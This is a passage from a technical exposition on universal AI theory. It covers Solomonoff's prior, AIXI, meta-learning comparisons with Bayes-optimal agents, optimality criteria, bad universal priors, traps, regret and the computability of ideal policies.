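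Hutter describes the scheme as joining two old principles: Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data, and Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple ones. Some such preference is unavoidable with infinitely many hypotheses. If their weights add up to 1, only finitely many can have a weight above any given level, so the weights must shrink along any list of programs. Solomonoff's particular rule also has a mathematical justification, which is that his weights are smaller than those of any computable prior by at most a constant factor. That factor depends on the length of the program needed to describe the other prior. Someone who adopts Solomonoff's prior therefore doesn't lose much compared with a colleague who had a simple and better one, though neither argument shows that the world is simple.

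The mathematician Leonid Levin defined a closely related mixture over probability distributions. It includes every lower semicomputable distribution, one whose probabilities a program can approach from below with ever better estimates, though it may never be possible to tell how close the estimates are. Each distribution $\nu$ has a weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

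This class contains every computable distribution, and Leike points out that current physical theories are computable. It also has other members, because a program can list the larger class but no program can list exactly the computable distributions. Doing so would require a general way to tell whether a program will keep producing output or get stuck, and none exists. For some members of the larger class, the probabilities of the next symbol can add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the chance that no further symbol ever comes.

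The definition still depends on the choice of universal computer. Adding a fixed translator to the front of a program lets it run on another such computer, so the choice changes $K$ by at most a constant. But the constant can be large, and Leike notes that this rules out finite-data guarantees that hold for every choice of computer.

### How fast the predictions improve

Solomonoff's prior comes with a strong guarantee for prediction. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that really generates the symbols $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and suppose it belongs to the class. Hutter gives the following bound for any Bayesian mixture:

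$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{x} \big(\mu(x \mid x_{<t}) - \xi(x \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le \ln \frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

The left side is the expected squared error of the predicted probabilities, summed over all time. The mixture $\xi$ is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is $w(\mu)\mu$, so $\xi$ is at least $w(\mu)\mu$. The logarithm of $\mu/\xi$ for the whole sequence is therefore at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$. Its expected value is a sum with one term per step, the relative entropy between the true and predicted probabilities, and each term is at least as large as the squared error at that step.

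With a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the limit on the total squared error is $K(\mu) \ln 2$, or about 0.69 for each bit in the description of $\mu$. If that description takes 1,000 bits, the total is at most 693, so the predicted probability of a given symbol is off by more than 0.1 at most about 69,300 times on average, even if the sequence never ends. Leike gives a tighter result for sequences that follow a definite rule. A predictor that always guesses the most probable symbol makes at most about 1.4 errors for each bit of a program that generates the sequence.

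These bounds limit the total error but not when it occurs. A predictor may be right for a billion steps and still have errors to come. Leike also shows that the remaining doubt about a computable sequence shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. Some very distant steps, such as step $10^{100}$, have short descriptions, so a program that breaks the pattern at exactly that step is also short and keeps a noticeable weight until the step has passed.

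The guarantee requires the true environment $\mu$ to be in the class, or at least close to a member of it. Hutter shows that if $\mu$ is not in the class but its relative entropy from some member never exceeds $c$, the bound still holds with that member's weight in place of $\mu$'s and with $c$ added.

### AIXI

AIXI combines Solomonoff's prior with expectimax. Its programs take the agent's actions as input and print percepts, and they have to print each percept before reading the next action, so that no percept depends on what the agent does later. At step $t$, AIXI takes the action

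$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[\sum_{k=t}^{m} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k\right] \sum_{p \,:\, U(p,\, a_{1:m}) \text{ starts with } e_{1:m}} 2^{-|p|}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that output the percepts $e_1, \dots, e_m$ when given the actions $a_1, \dots, a_m$. The percepts before step $t$ are the ones the agent has received, so a program that gets any of them wrong contributes nothing. For deterministic programs, Bayes' rule amounts to eliminating those that don't reproduce the received percepts. The percepts from step $t$ onward are ones the agent might receive in the future.

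Dividing this weight by the total weight of the programs that fit the history would turn it into a probability. The formula leaves out the division because it would scale every option by the same factor and so wouldn't change which action is best.

The bracket contains the discounted rewards the agent would collect in that future, from now until the last step $m$. The familiar alternating sums over percepts and maxima over actions appear to its left. The $\arg\max$ at the front picks the best first action. The agent takes that action, receives a real percept, adds both to the history and repeats the calculation.

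Leike notes that one can also define AIXI as the Bayes-optimal policy for the class of all lower semicomputable environments, with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$. The formula has no learning rate or exploration rate, but someone has to specify the sets of actions and percepts (including rewards), the discount factor, the last step and the universal computer. Some choices of universal computer give AIXI a prior that makes it behave very badly.

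At the two levers, AIXI would give weight to every program that could be running the machine, rather than starting with even odds on worlds A and B. In one such program, lever 2 gives a reward of 1 on the first pull and nothing afterwards. That program would keep some weight after lever 2 had given its first reward. If its history included a long enough description of the machine's rules, AIXI could still come close to the 1.3 of the simple calculation, which leaves out almost all of these programs.

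The guarantee for predictions carries over only partly to actions. Leike proves that if the true environment is in the class, the value the mixture assigns to the agent's own policy converges to the policy's true value. The theorem doesn't cover actions the agent never takes.

In the lever example, a Bayes-optimal agent can keep pulling the worse lever forever. Suppose the agent never stops acting, has $\gamma = 0.9$, and gives world A a probability of 0.1. Trying lever 2 is worthwhile only if that probability is above 0.13, so the agent always pulls lever 1. Its predictions about its next percept are all exactly right. But if it is in world A, it collects a discounted total of 6 when it could have had 10, and it never finds out.

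A predictor of sequences can't get stuck like this, because the next symbol appears whatever it guessed, whereas someone who never pulls lever 2 doesn't see what it would have paid. Hutter extends the guarantee to bets that don't influence the outcome, such as bets on the weather, which the gambler sees even on days without a bet. The average profit of a gambler who uses the mixture approaches that of one who knows the true probabilities, and after $n$ rounds the gap is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

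### Comparing trained networks with the Bayes-optimal policy

Researchers can measure a learning system against the Bayes-optimal policy if they draw the tasks from a known prior and the tasks are small enough to solve exactly. They train a neural network on many such tasks, a process called meta-learning. Then they freeze the network and give it new tasks, to which it can adapt only by using its record of what has happened so far. The average reward over tasks drawn from the prior is $V^\pi_\xi$, which the Bayes-optimal policy maximises, so a network that did as well as possible in training would be Bayes-optimal.

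In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran an early, detailed test of whether real networks learn Bayes-optimal behaviour. They used ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms with unknown average payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps. For the bandits, they computed the optimum with Gittins indices, a method that scores each arm from its own record alone and picks the arm with the highest score. Because several policies can be optimal, they compared the rewards the agents earned rather than their individual choices. After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the optimum in both kinds of task.

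The researchers also compared the internal computations of the networks and the Bayes-optimal agent. To predict a coin of unknown bias, it is enough to count heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads should lead to the same internal state. The Bayes-optimal agent could imitate the networks' computations well, but the networks couldn't always imitate the optimal agent's, probably because they also kept track of the order. This difference matters for theories about how networks work, but it doesn't count against the networks under an optimal standard, which concerns only behaviour.

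Two-armed bandits are fairly easy tests, however. Kuo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks, including one much like the two levers. In their "oracle bandit", one of ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh arm pays no more than 1, but the amount reveals which arm pays 5. A random choice among the first ten pays 1.4 on average, so the agent has to accept a lower expected reward on the first pull to collect 5 on later ones. A standard network trained only on reward learnt to pull the eleventh arm first but didn't use the information consistently. A second network, with a part trained to predict the next observation and reward, learnt the Bayes-optimal policy. Both networks came close to the optimum on the simple bandits and the easier Tiger tasks, but only the second did so on the hardest Tiger task, where the tiger moved and the clues were least reliable.

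Success also depends on what the trainers reward. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) studied how transformers, the type of network behind current language models, guess a hidden target after consulting tools that give noisy clues. Each consultation reduces the reward for a correct answer. Suppose there are two equally likely targets, one tool that is right 80% of the time, and a reward of 1 that shrinks by 10% with each use. Guessing immediately has an expected reward of 0.5. Using the tool once raises it to $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, and using it more than once gives less than that.

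Wu and colleagues trained some networks on the final outcome and others on scores for individual steps, and the two groups learnt different ways of deciding. The researchers prove that step-by-step scores are safe exactly when every action that is best for the total score is also best for the final outcome. A score based only on the latest clue can fail this condition, because earlier clues may change which action is best. When the researchers brought the scores closer to meeting the condition, the networks' decisions shifted accordingly. So a network may fall short of the Bayes-optimal policy for one reward because training moved it toward the best policy for another.

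A network can also end up with a different prior from the one its trainers used. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, looked for the prior implicit in a trained network by letting it generate long sequences without any input data. In the simplest case, they trained it on tosses of coins whose bias was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The share of ones in each long sequence is then a sample from the network's prior over the bias. If the network is first given some data, the shares are samples from its posterior, which is the prior updated on that data. After 5 ones in 32 tosses, for instance, Bayes' rule gives a posterior with a mean of $6/34$, or about 0.18. The network's prior and posterior both closely matched the correct ones.

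The method is useful because people with different beliefs can make the same prediction. Someone who is sure a coin is fair and someone who has no idea of its bias both give heads a probability of ½ on the first toss. Aswadi and colleagues also reproduced an earlier finding that complicates the theory of meta-learning. When researchers train a transformer on a fixed list of tasks, the Bayes-optimal predictor expects every new task to come from that list. But if the list is long enough, the transformer behaves as if tasks came from the broader distribution the list was drawn from. This may be more useful in practice, but it is not optimal for the prior the network was trained on.

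Agents can also be compared with Thompson sampling, a simple and popular method in which the agent picks one environment at random, according to its current weights, and acts as if it were the real one. This method isn't Bayes-optimal. At the levers with one pull left, it chooses lever 2 half the time and averages 0.55 instead of the optimal 0.6. Over two pulls, picking an environment again before each, it averages 1.225 instead of 1.3. Earlier theory suggested that transformers trained to predict the best action from a record of past play would, under ideal conditions, behave like Thompson sampling.

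*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim on three kinds of bandit. If a network is a posterior sampler, rearranging its record without changing the totals shouldn't affect its choices. Its current probability of choosing an arm should also equal the average of its later probabilities, taken over the futures it predicts. All the networks failed the first test. Those that could predict rewards, which the second test requires, failed that one too. They failed even when they earned about as much as Thompson sampling.

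A Bayes-optimal agent can also fail the second test. With two pulls left, it is certain to choose lever 2 now but expects only a ½ probability of choosing it next time. The first failure is harder to reconcile with optimal behaviour, since the order of past payoffs carries no information in these bandits, and an agent that breaks ties in a fixed way would have no reason to respond to it. But Chen and colleagues tested for systematic differences in the networks' choices, and such differences may be too small to reduce reward much.

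## What "optimal" can mean across many environments

No policy is best in every environment. On the two-lever machine, lever 2 is the best first pull in world A, where it always gives a reward of 1. In world B, lever 2 gives nothing, so the best first pull is lever 1, which gives 0.6. The agent has to make that pull before it has seen anything, so it can't be sure of choosing the best lever in both worlds.

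Leike considers two simple standards and rejects both. The first requires the highest possible reward at every step, but in many environments no action produces it. The second requires the agent to follow the true environment's optimal policy from the first step, so the agent would have to know in advance which environment it was in. Setting a standard for unknown environments therefore means choosing a criterion for comparing policies across a whole class of environments.

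### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. The two-lever machine with two pulls allows six policies: the agent can pull lever 1 and then either lever, or it can pull lever 2 and choose a second lever for each of the two possible results. Pulling lever 1 twice totals 1.2 in both worlds. Pulling lever 2 and switching only if it pays nothing totals 2 in A and 0.6 in B. These two policies are Pareto optimal. The other four aren't, because each does no better than the switching policy in either world and worse in at least one.

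Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better in some environment without doing worse in another. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average over the class of environments than AIXI, which already has the highest. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class AIXI uses.

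Leike and Hutter start by assuming that some policy $\tilde\pi$ beats $\pi$ in this sense. The two policies must then choose differently after some history that both can reach. They construct a "buddy environment" for $\pi$, which replays the percepts of that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the action $\pi$ would take, and 0 forever otherwise. In that environment $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption. The buddy environment depends only on a finite history and a single action, so a program can compute it even if no program can compute $\pi$. AIXI's class therefore contains this environment.

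The lever machine shows the same effect on a small scale. Add a world C, in which lever 2 pays nothing on the first pull and 1 on the second. Pulling lever 2 twice, whatever happens, totals 1 in C, while switching after the first failure totals 0.6. Adding C therefore makes this policy Pareto optimal, though it looked foolish with only two worlds. In a class that contains every computable environment, each mistake has some world that rewards it. Leike and Hutter point out that their buddy environments have only finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is also useless for much smaller classes.

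### Averages weighted by a prior

To say that world C is far-fetched and should count for little, one needs weights. Three criteria use them. Bayes optimality, from the previous section, asks for the highest value in the mixture $\xi$. Balanced Pareto optimality asks that, against every rival $\tilde\pi$, the policy's weighted gains at least make up for its weighted losses:

$$\sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\left(V^{\pi}_{\nu} - V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}\right) \ge 0$$

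The third is a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. They summarised many definitions of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned the summary into a formula:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

This sum is the policy's value in the mixture, $V^\pi_\xi$. Moving the rival policy's terms to the other side of the balanced condition gives $V^\pi_\xi \ge V^{\tilde\pi}_\xi$. So all three criteria select the policies with the highest value in the mixture, apart from differences at histories those policies never reach.

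*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of ideas about machine intelligence, still describes AIXI as the upper bound of the intelligence measure "by definition". AIXI gets the top score because it uses the same weights as the measure, so the score is not independent evidence that AIXI behaves intelligently.

With other weights the result can reverse. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled to the same range. AIXI with a given prior takes some first action. We can define an environment in which that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. A new prior gives this environment 99% of the weight and spreads the remaining 1% over the whole class as before. Under the new prior, the original AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Both priors are universal, meaning they give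 every environment in the class some weight.

### Bad universal priors

An odd choice of universal computer is tolerable for prediction, because it changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no similar guarantee. They construct priors that satisfy the usual definition but make the agent behave terribly.

Their indifference prior applies to an agent that has two actions, 0 and 1, and cares about only the first $m$ steps. They build a universal computer that reads each of the first $m$ bits of a program as an instruction to flip or keep the agent's action at that step, then runs the rest of the program on the resulting actions. Since the prior treats program bits as coin tosses, each action has an even chance of being flipped, whatever the agent does. The agent's choices therefore don't affect the probabilities of its percepts, so every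 policy is Bayes-optimal. This computer is peculiar in that it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and a longer agent lifetime requires a new one.

The dogmatic prior is more worrying. To construct it, we take any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, and a small number ε. For each environment in the class, we define a companion that behaves identically as long as the agent follows $\pi$ but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. We then leave a share ε of the prior weight on the original environments and move the rest to their companions.

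An agent that follows $\pi$ receives the same percepts from an environment as from that environment's companion, so Bayes' rule never shifts weight between them. However long the agent has followed $\pi$, it assigns only probability ε to receiving any reward after deviating, so deviating has a value of at most ε. Following $\pi$ has the same expected value as it had under the original prior. The agent therefore keeps to $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to yield more than ε.

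Suppose ε is 0.01 and $\pi$ is "always pull lever 1". Once the agent has learnt how much reward lever 1 gives, it expects about 0.6 a step from following $\pi$ and at most 0.01 from anything else, so it never pulls lever 2. Or suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for $\pi$, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. If the agent cares only about the next reward, the threat no longer works and AIXI does learn to predict.

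Leike and Hutter use this construction to show that, for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI's value arbitrarily close to that policy's value in every environment. Some versions of AIXI therefore score close to the minimum on an intelligence measure that uses different weights. For some choice of weights, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

Leike adds a third example, the Gödel prior, which targets AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI. AIXItl follows a policy only after finding a proof that the policy doesn't overestimate its own value. Leike alters the universal computer so that it first searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and would report an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the alteration makes no difference. But by Gödel's theorem arithmetic can't prove its own consistency,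 so AIXItl can't rule out the impossible value. It therefore never verifies any policy and has none to follow.

### Doing well eventually

Asymptotic optimality needs no weights over environments because it evaluates the agent in each one separately. At each step, the agent's value from then on is compared with the best value any policy could achieve from the same history. The agent is asymptotically optimal if this gap, $V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$, approaches zero in every environment $\mu$ of the class, so early mistakes don't count against it. Both values must be divided by the total remaining discount weight, since otherwise the gap would shrink merely because later rewards count for less.

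There are several versions, which differ in how the gap has to shrink.

| Version | What approaches zero | An agent that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap, with probability 1 | Inq, if its horizon stays bounded |
| In mean | The expected gap | Thompson sampling |
| Weak | The average gap over all steps so far, with probability 1 | BayesExp, if its horizon grows more slowly than its age |

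The horizon in the table is the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent, up to some small margin. For example, the horizon calculated earlier for $\gamma = 0.99$ was 459 steps.

AIXI achieves none of these. Hutter had conjectured that it would achieve the weak version, but Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that no Bayes-optimal agent does so in the class of all computable environments. In one example environment, one action always gives a reward of ½ and the other starts a long stretch without reward. If a Bayes-optimal agent kept exploring this stretch forever, its true value would be close to zero each time it did so, and since it learns to predict the value of its own policy, its estimate would eventually be close to zero too. But the true environment is deterministic and always fits the percepts, so the agent never gives it less than its prior weight. The agent therefore always expects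 at least a fixed positive value from the action that gives ½, and can't rationally choose to explore when it expects almost nothing from doing so. At some point it stops exploring. In another environment, identical up to that point, the long stretch afterwards leads to a large reward, which the agent never finds.

Leike reports that Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The argument works for any positive weights, so the effect doesn't depend on a perverse prior.

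An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep exploring forever, each time for its whole horizon, in case something has changed since it last looked. It also has to explore rarely enough that the lost reward becomes negligible. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no deterministic policy can do both well enough to be strongly asymptotically optimal. In their example, "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal policy must stop making long runs of "down" after some step, since each run would reduce its value by at least a quarter. A second environment is identical except that a long run of "down" after that step unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The policy never finds this reward, so its value stays at least ¼ below the best possible from then on.

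The weak version allows long runs of "down" as long as they take up a vanishing share of the agent's life. Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal for discount functions whose horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, because each full exploration uses up a fixed share of the agent's life so far.

The result for the strong version does not rule out agents that make some choices at random. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores less and less often but never stops, because the sum of $1/t$ is infinite. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this idea in Inq, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. For every length $m$, Inq finds the $m$-step plan from which it expects to learn most, measured by how much the plan would change the weights it gives to environments.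 It follows such plans with a probability proportional to the expected information, up to a cap that is lower for longer plans. Otherwise, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

At each step of an exploration plan, Inq decides at random whether to continue, because being locked into long explorations would make its value collapse again and again. The researchers choose a prior that leaves Inq only a finite amount of information to gain, so the probability of exploring goes to zero. They prove that Inq's value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided Inq doesn't become more and more far-sighted over time. The prior affects how long this takes but not whether it happens.

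The other two agents explore differently. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, acts like a Bayes-optimal agent until it expects to gain more than a set amount of information from exploring, and then explores for a whole horizon. Leike's version of Thompson sampling draws an environment at random and acts as if it were the true one for a whole horizon before drawing another. Leike proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean and gives an example in which it is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues describe it as weakly optimal, but Leike left that question open.

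An agent that acts well in the limit can lose a lot of reward along the way. In one of Leike's examples, arm 1 of a bandit gives a reward slightly below 1, one of $n$ other arms gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. Suppose arm 1 gives 0.99, there are 100 other arms, and the agent has 100 pulls. The Bayes-optimal agent always pulls arm 1 and loses 1 in total compared with an agent that knows the best arm. Thompson sampling loses about 50 on average while it searches for that arm. The asymptotic criteria also set no deadline, so a policy can waste any finite number of steps and still satisfy them.

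### Traps

Some losses caused by searching continue after the search ends. In a modified version of the lever machine, a single pull of lever 2 ends all reward forever in world B, but lever 2 still gives a reward of 1 every time in world A.

Let $p$ be the agent's probability for world A, and suppose $n$ pulls are left. Switching to lever 2 now is worth $pn$ on average, and staying with lever 1 is worth $0.6n$. Trying lever 2 is therefore worthwhile only if $p$ is above 0.6, however many pulls are left. Discounting doesn't change this threshold, because it scales both values equally. Waiting doesn't help either, because pulling lever 1 gives no evidence about which world the agent is in. In the original case, the threshold fell to 0.015 with a hundred pulls, because a failed experiment lost only one pull's reward. Here it loses the reward from every remaining pull.

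A Bayes-optimal agent with $p = 0.5$ never pulls lever 2, so it never learns which world it is in. If it is in world A, it gets 0.4 less per step than it could, forever. Its choice is still right under its own prior, because trying lever 2 would average only 0.5 per step. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) points out more generally that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or enters them.

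An asymptotically optimal agent, by contrast, must eventually switch to lever 2 in world A, because otherwise its value would stay at 0.6 when the best possible is 1. The two worlds look the same until it switches, so it will also pull lever 2 in world B and lose all future reward. It is then optimal by this criterion, because no policy can get any reward from that history, so the gap between the agent's value and the best available value is zero.

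Lattimore and Hutter noticed this in the paper that defined strong and weak asymptotic optimality, and thought it probably unavoidable for agents that learn in environments with traps. Leike writes that in such a class of environments, an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. To be asymptotically optimal, it has to try every action, because any unexplored one might lead to a large reward. BayesExp even has to take actions to which it assigns a very high probability of disaster. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of these agents, concludes that asymptotic optimality isn't a particularly good measure in general environments. That seems right, at least if the measure is meant to describe ideal behaviour, because it isn't ideal to try every action regardless of the danger.

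### Regret

Regret does count the damage from a trap. It compares the agent's total reward over $m$ steps with that of the best policy for the environment, starting from the beginning:

$$R_m(\pi, \mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right]$$

The usual requirement is that regret grow more slowly than $m$, so that the average loss per step approaches zero. An agent on the original lever machine can easily meet this requirement by trying lever 2 once and then keeping the better lever. Its regret is 0 in world A and 0.6 in world B, however long it plays.

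With the trap it is impossible. Let $f$ be the share of its steps that the agent expects to take before its first pull of lever 2. This share is the same in both worlds, because they look the same until that pull. The agent's regret is at least $0.4fm$ in world A and $0.6(1-f)m$ in world B. The best compromise is $f = 0.6$, which an agent can achieve by pulling lever 2 at the start with probability 0.4 and otherwise never pulling it. It then loses an average of 0.24 per step in either world, and no policy can keep its loss below that in both.

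Sublinear regret becomes possible if mistakes are repairable. Leike compares an agent that plays as badly as possible up to step $t$ and then switches to the optimal policy with one that plays optimally throughout. He calls an environment recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step $t$ onward goes to zero as $t$ grows. In such environments, asymptotic optimality in mean implies sublinear regret, so Thompson sampling has sublinear regret. This result requires a discount function that stays positive and never increases, and a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age.

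Ordinary discounting by a constant $\gamma$ meets these conditions but makes recoverability hard to achieve. The horizon stays the same length, so repairs must get faster and faster for the share of it they take up to shrink to zero. If the horizon slowly lengthens, a much wider range of environments is recoverable.

Low regret doesn't imply asymptotic optimality in the strong sense. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and a policy pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only ten bad pulls in the first thousand steps, so its average loss soon becomes small. But at every bad pull its value is at least $1-\gamma$ below the best available, and the bad pulls never stop.

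### How far the ideal depends on the prior

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, which depends on the choice of universal computer. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, and criteria that weight the environments depend on the weights chosen. AIXI doesn't achieve asymptotic optimality, and no agent can guarantee sublinear regret. Hutter had expected AIXI to be universally optimal, but Leike writes in his thesis that no nontrivial result still supports this independently of the prior. There are several replies to this conclusion.

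One reply is that the bad priors come from absurd computers, and that a natural computer would give a sensible prior. This has some force, since the existence of a dogmatic prior doesn't show that ordinary priors are dogmatic. But it is hard to say what "natural" means. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank universal computers by how easily others simulate them, but found that no such ranking exists. Another idea is to accept only computers that can simulate a reference computer, and be simulated by it, using short translation programs. But the computer behind a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 needs only about 7 extra bits to run the reference computer's programs. In the other direction, much of the translation program is a description of the dogmatic policy, which is very short for "always pull lever 1". The test also depends on already having a good reference computer. And even a natural prior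 would not remove the good enough effect, which applies to all of these priors.

A more promising reply is to give the agent a long record of experience before it starts. If the record includes harmless deviations from $\pi$, it rules out most of the companions in the dogmatic prior. The remaining ones start punishing deviation only later, and specifying when takes extra bits. A theorem of Hutter's supports the idea. Roughly, if some other policy has explored enough for good behaviour to be possible in every environment of the class, a Bayes-optimal agent that takes over late enough will act almost optimally in the true one. Leike stresses that the other policy has to do the exploring, and that the agent can't check when it has seen enough, because it doesn't know the true environment. On the machine with the trap, one recorded pull of lever 2 would give the agent all the information it needs,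 but someone else would have to have pulled it.

*Golden Handcuffs* develops a related approach with living mentors. It scales the agent's rewards to lie near the top of the range the agent considers possible, so the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. The agent hands control to a mentor at random times, less and less often, and whenever it loses confidence that it can keep its rewards high. It has low regret compared with the best of its mentors. This standard may be more sensible for many purposes, but it is weaker than low regret compared with the best policy, since an agent whose mentors all avoid lever 2 can meet it and still lose 0.4 a step in world A.

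Other theorists restrict the class of environments. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the last percept and action, and the agent can never be permanently cut off from any part of the environment. If the prior covers only such processes with finitely many states, and the agent's horizon keeps growing, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. With a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent again. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that agents which act on the most favourable hypothesis not yet ruled out are asymptotically optimal in any finite class, and in infinite classes that are compact, which roughly means that finitely many environments come close to all the others. But optimism works badly in environments with traps, and so does adding exploration to AIXI, which *Embedded Universal Predictive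 Intelligence* (2025) recommends as a remedy for bad priors.

Finally, the standard can leave out the prior. Researchers in statistical learning theory usually look for a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data, and for agents this would mean a bound on regret in every environment of the class. A prior could still help in building the agent, but the standard would be the bound. The advantage is that the bound applies to the environment the agent is actually in, whereas Bayes optimality only guarantees the best average performance under the prior. However, the class must exclude traps, and even then the bounds can be weak. For example, suppose a lock has a 20-digit binary code and lets the agent start again after every mistake. Specifying the code takes only about 20 bits, but an agent without any clues needs about half a million attempts on average to find it. A bound that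 covers all simple environments must be loose enough to cover this one.

Judging each environment separately also doesn't remove the need to decide how much each one matters. On the machine with the trap, an agent can minimise its worst-case regret by pulling lever 2 at the start with probability 0.4. A Bayes-optimal agent could do the same only if its probability for world A were exactly 0.6, which makes the two levers equally good. Someone who adopts the worst-case rule therefore acts as if they held that prior, even if they have no reason to believe it.

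## How far ideal policies lie beyond computation

A criterion and a prior together determine the best policy, but policies vary in how hard they are to compute, and a machine may be unable to follow the best one. Perfect play is feasible in Nim, while in chess it is computable but infeasible. Some policies cannot be computed by any program, although a program can produce guesses that eventually become right and stay right. For other policies, no program can produce even such guesses.

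In a Markov decision process, the agent always sees the state it is in, and the time needed to find the best policy grows only as a power of the size of the problem. Planning is much harder when the state is hidden. Over a limited number of steps, deciding whether any policy beats a given value is then PSPACE-complete, so in practice every known method can take exponentially long. Leike and Hutter note that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even if the agent's actions only gather information and never change the hidden state.

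Computability is also a weak requirement when AIXI has a fixed lifetime. Only finitely many policies differ within that lifetime, so the best one fits into a finite table, and some program prints that table, even if nobody knows which program it is. Computability becomes a nontrivial question only when a single program has to cover infinitely many cases, such as every history or every lifetime.

### From the halting problem upward

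In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If a program does halt, one can find out by running it for long enough. If it never halts, running it longer will never settle the matter. In symbols, program $n$ halts if

$$\exists k \; S(n, k)$$

where $S(n,k)$ means "program $n$ has halted by step $k$", which a computer can check.

Questions of this form, with one "there exists" in front of a checkable condition, make up the class $\Sigma_1$. A search can confirm a "yes" but perhaps not a "no". The opposite questions, such as whether a program runs forever, make up $\Pi_1$. A program can decide exactly the questions in both classes, which form $\Delta_1$.

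Harder questions need more alternations between "there exists" and "for all". Whether a program halts on every input is a $\Pi_2$ question, because it asks whether for every input there is a step by which the program has halted. Whether it halts on all but finitely many inputs is a $\Sigma_3$ question, because it asks whether there is a bound such that for every input above it there is a halting step. Logicians call this ranking the arithmetical hierarchy, and each level contains questions that no lower level does. One can also reach higher levels with oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no program can. Given an oracle for the halting problem, an ordinary search can confirm a "yes" to any $\Sigma_2$ question, and an oracle for $\Sigma_2$ questions does the same for $\Sigma_3$.

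The class $\Delta_2$, which contains the questions in both $\Sigma_2$ and $\Pi_2$, is the important one for approximation. It is the class of limit computable problems. A function $f$ is limit computable if some program $\phi$ produces a sequence of guesses that converges to it:

$$\lim_{k \to \infty} \phi(x, k) = f(x)$$

The halting problem is limit computable. A program can start with the answer "never halts", run program $n$, and change the answer to "halts" if $n$ halts. The answer changes at most once and ends up correct. But while it is still "never halts", someone watching the program can't tell whether it is final.

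The same approach fails for the question of whether a program halts on every input. A computer could test the inputs in turn, guessing "no" while a test is running and briefly "yes" whenever one finishes. If the program halts on every input, these guesses keep switching forever. No other method converges to the right answer in every case. Leike and Hutter describe $\Delta_2$ as the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach.

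### A machine that no program can play perfectly

Even a known and simple environment can have a best policy that no program computes. Suppose a slot machine shows a number $n$ and lets the player press button A or button B once. Each button pays 1 with probability ½, plus a possible bonus that depends on what program $n$, in a fixed numbering of all programs, does when given $n$ as input. If the program halts after $t$ steps with output 0, the probability that A pays rises by $2^{-(t+1)}$. If the output is 1, the probability for B rises by that amount instead. For example, if the program halts after three steps with output 0, A pays with probability 0.5625 and B with probability 0.5.

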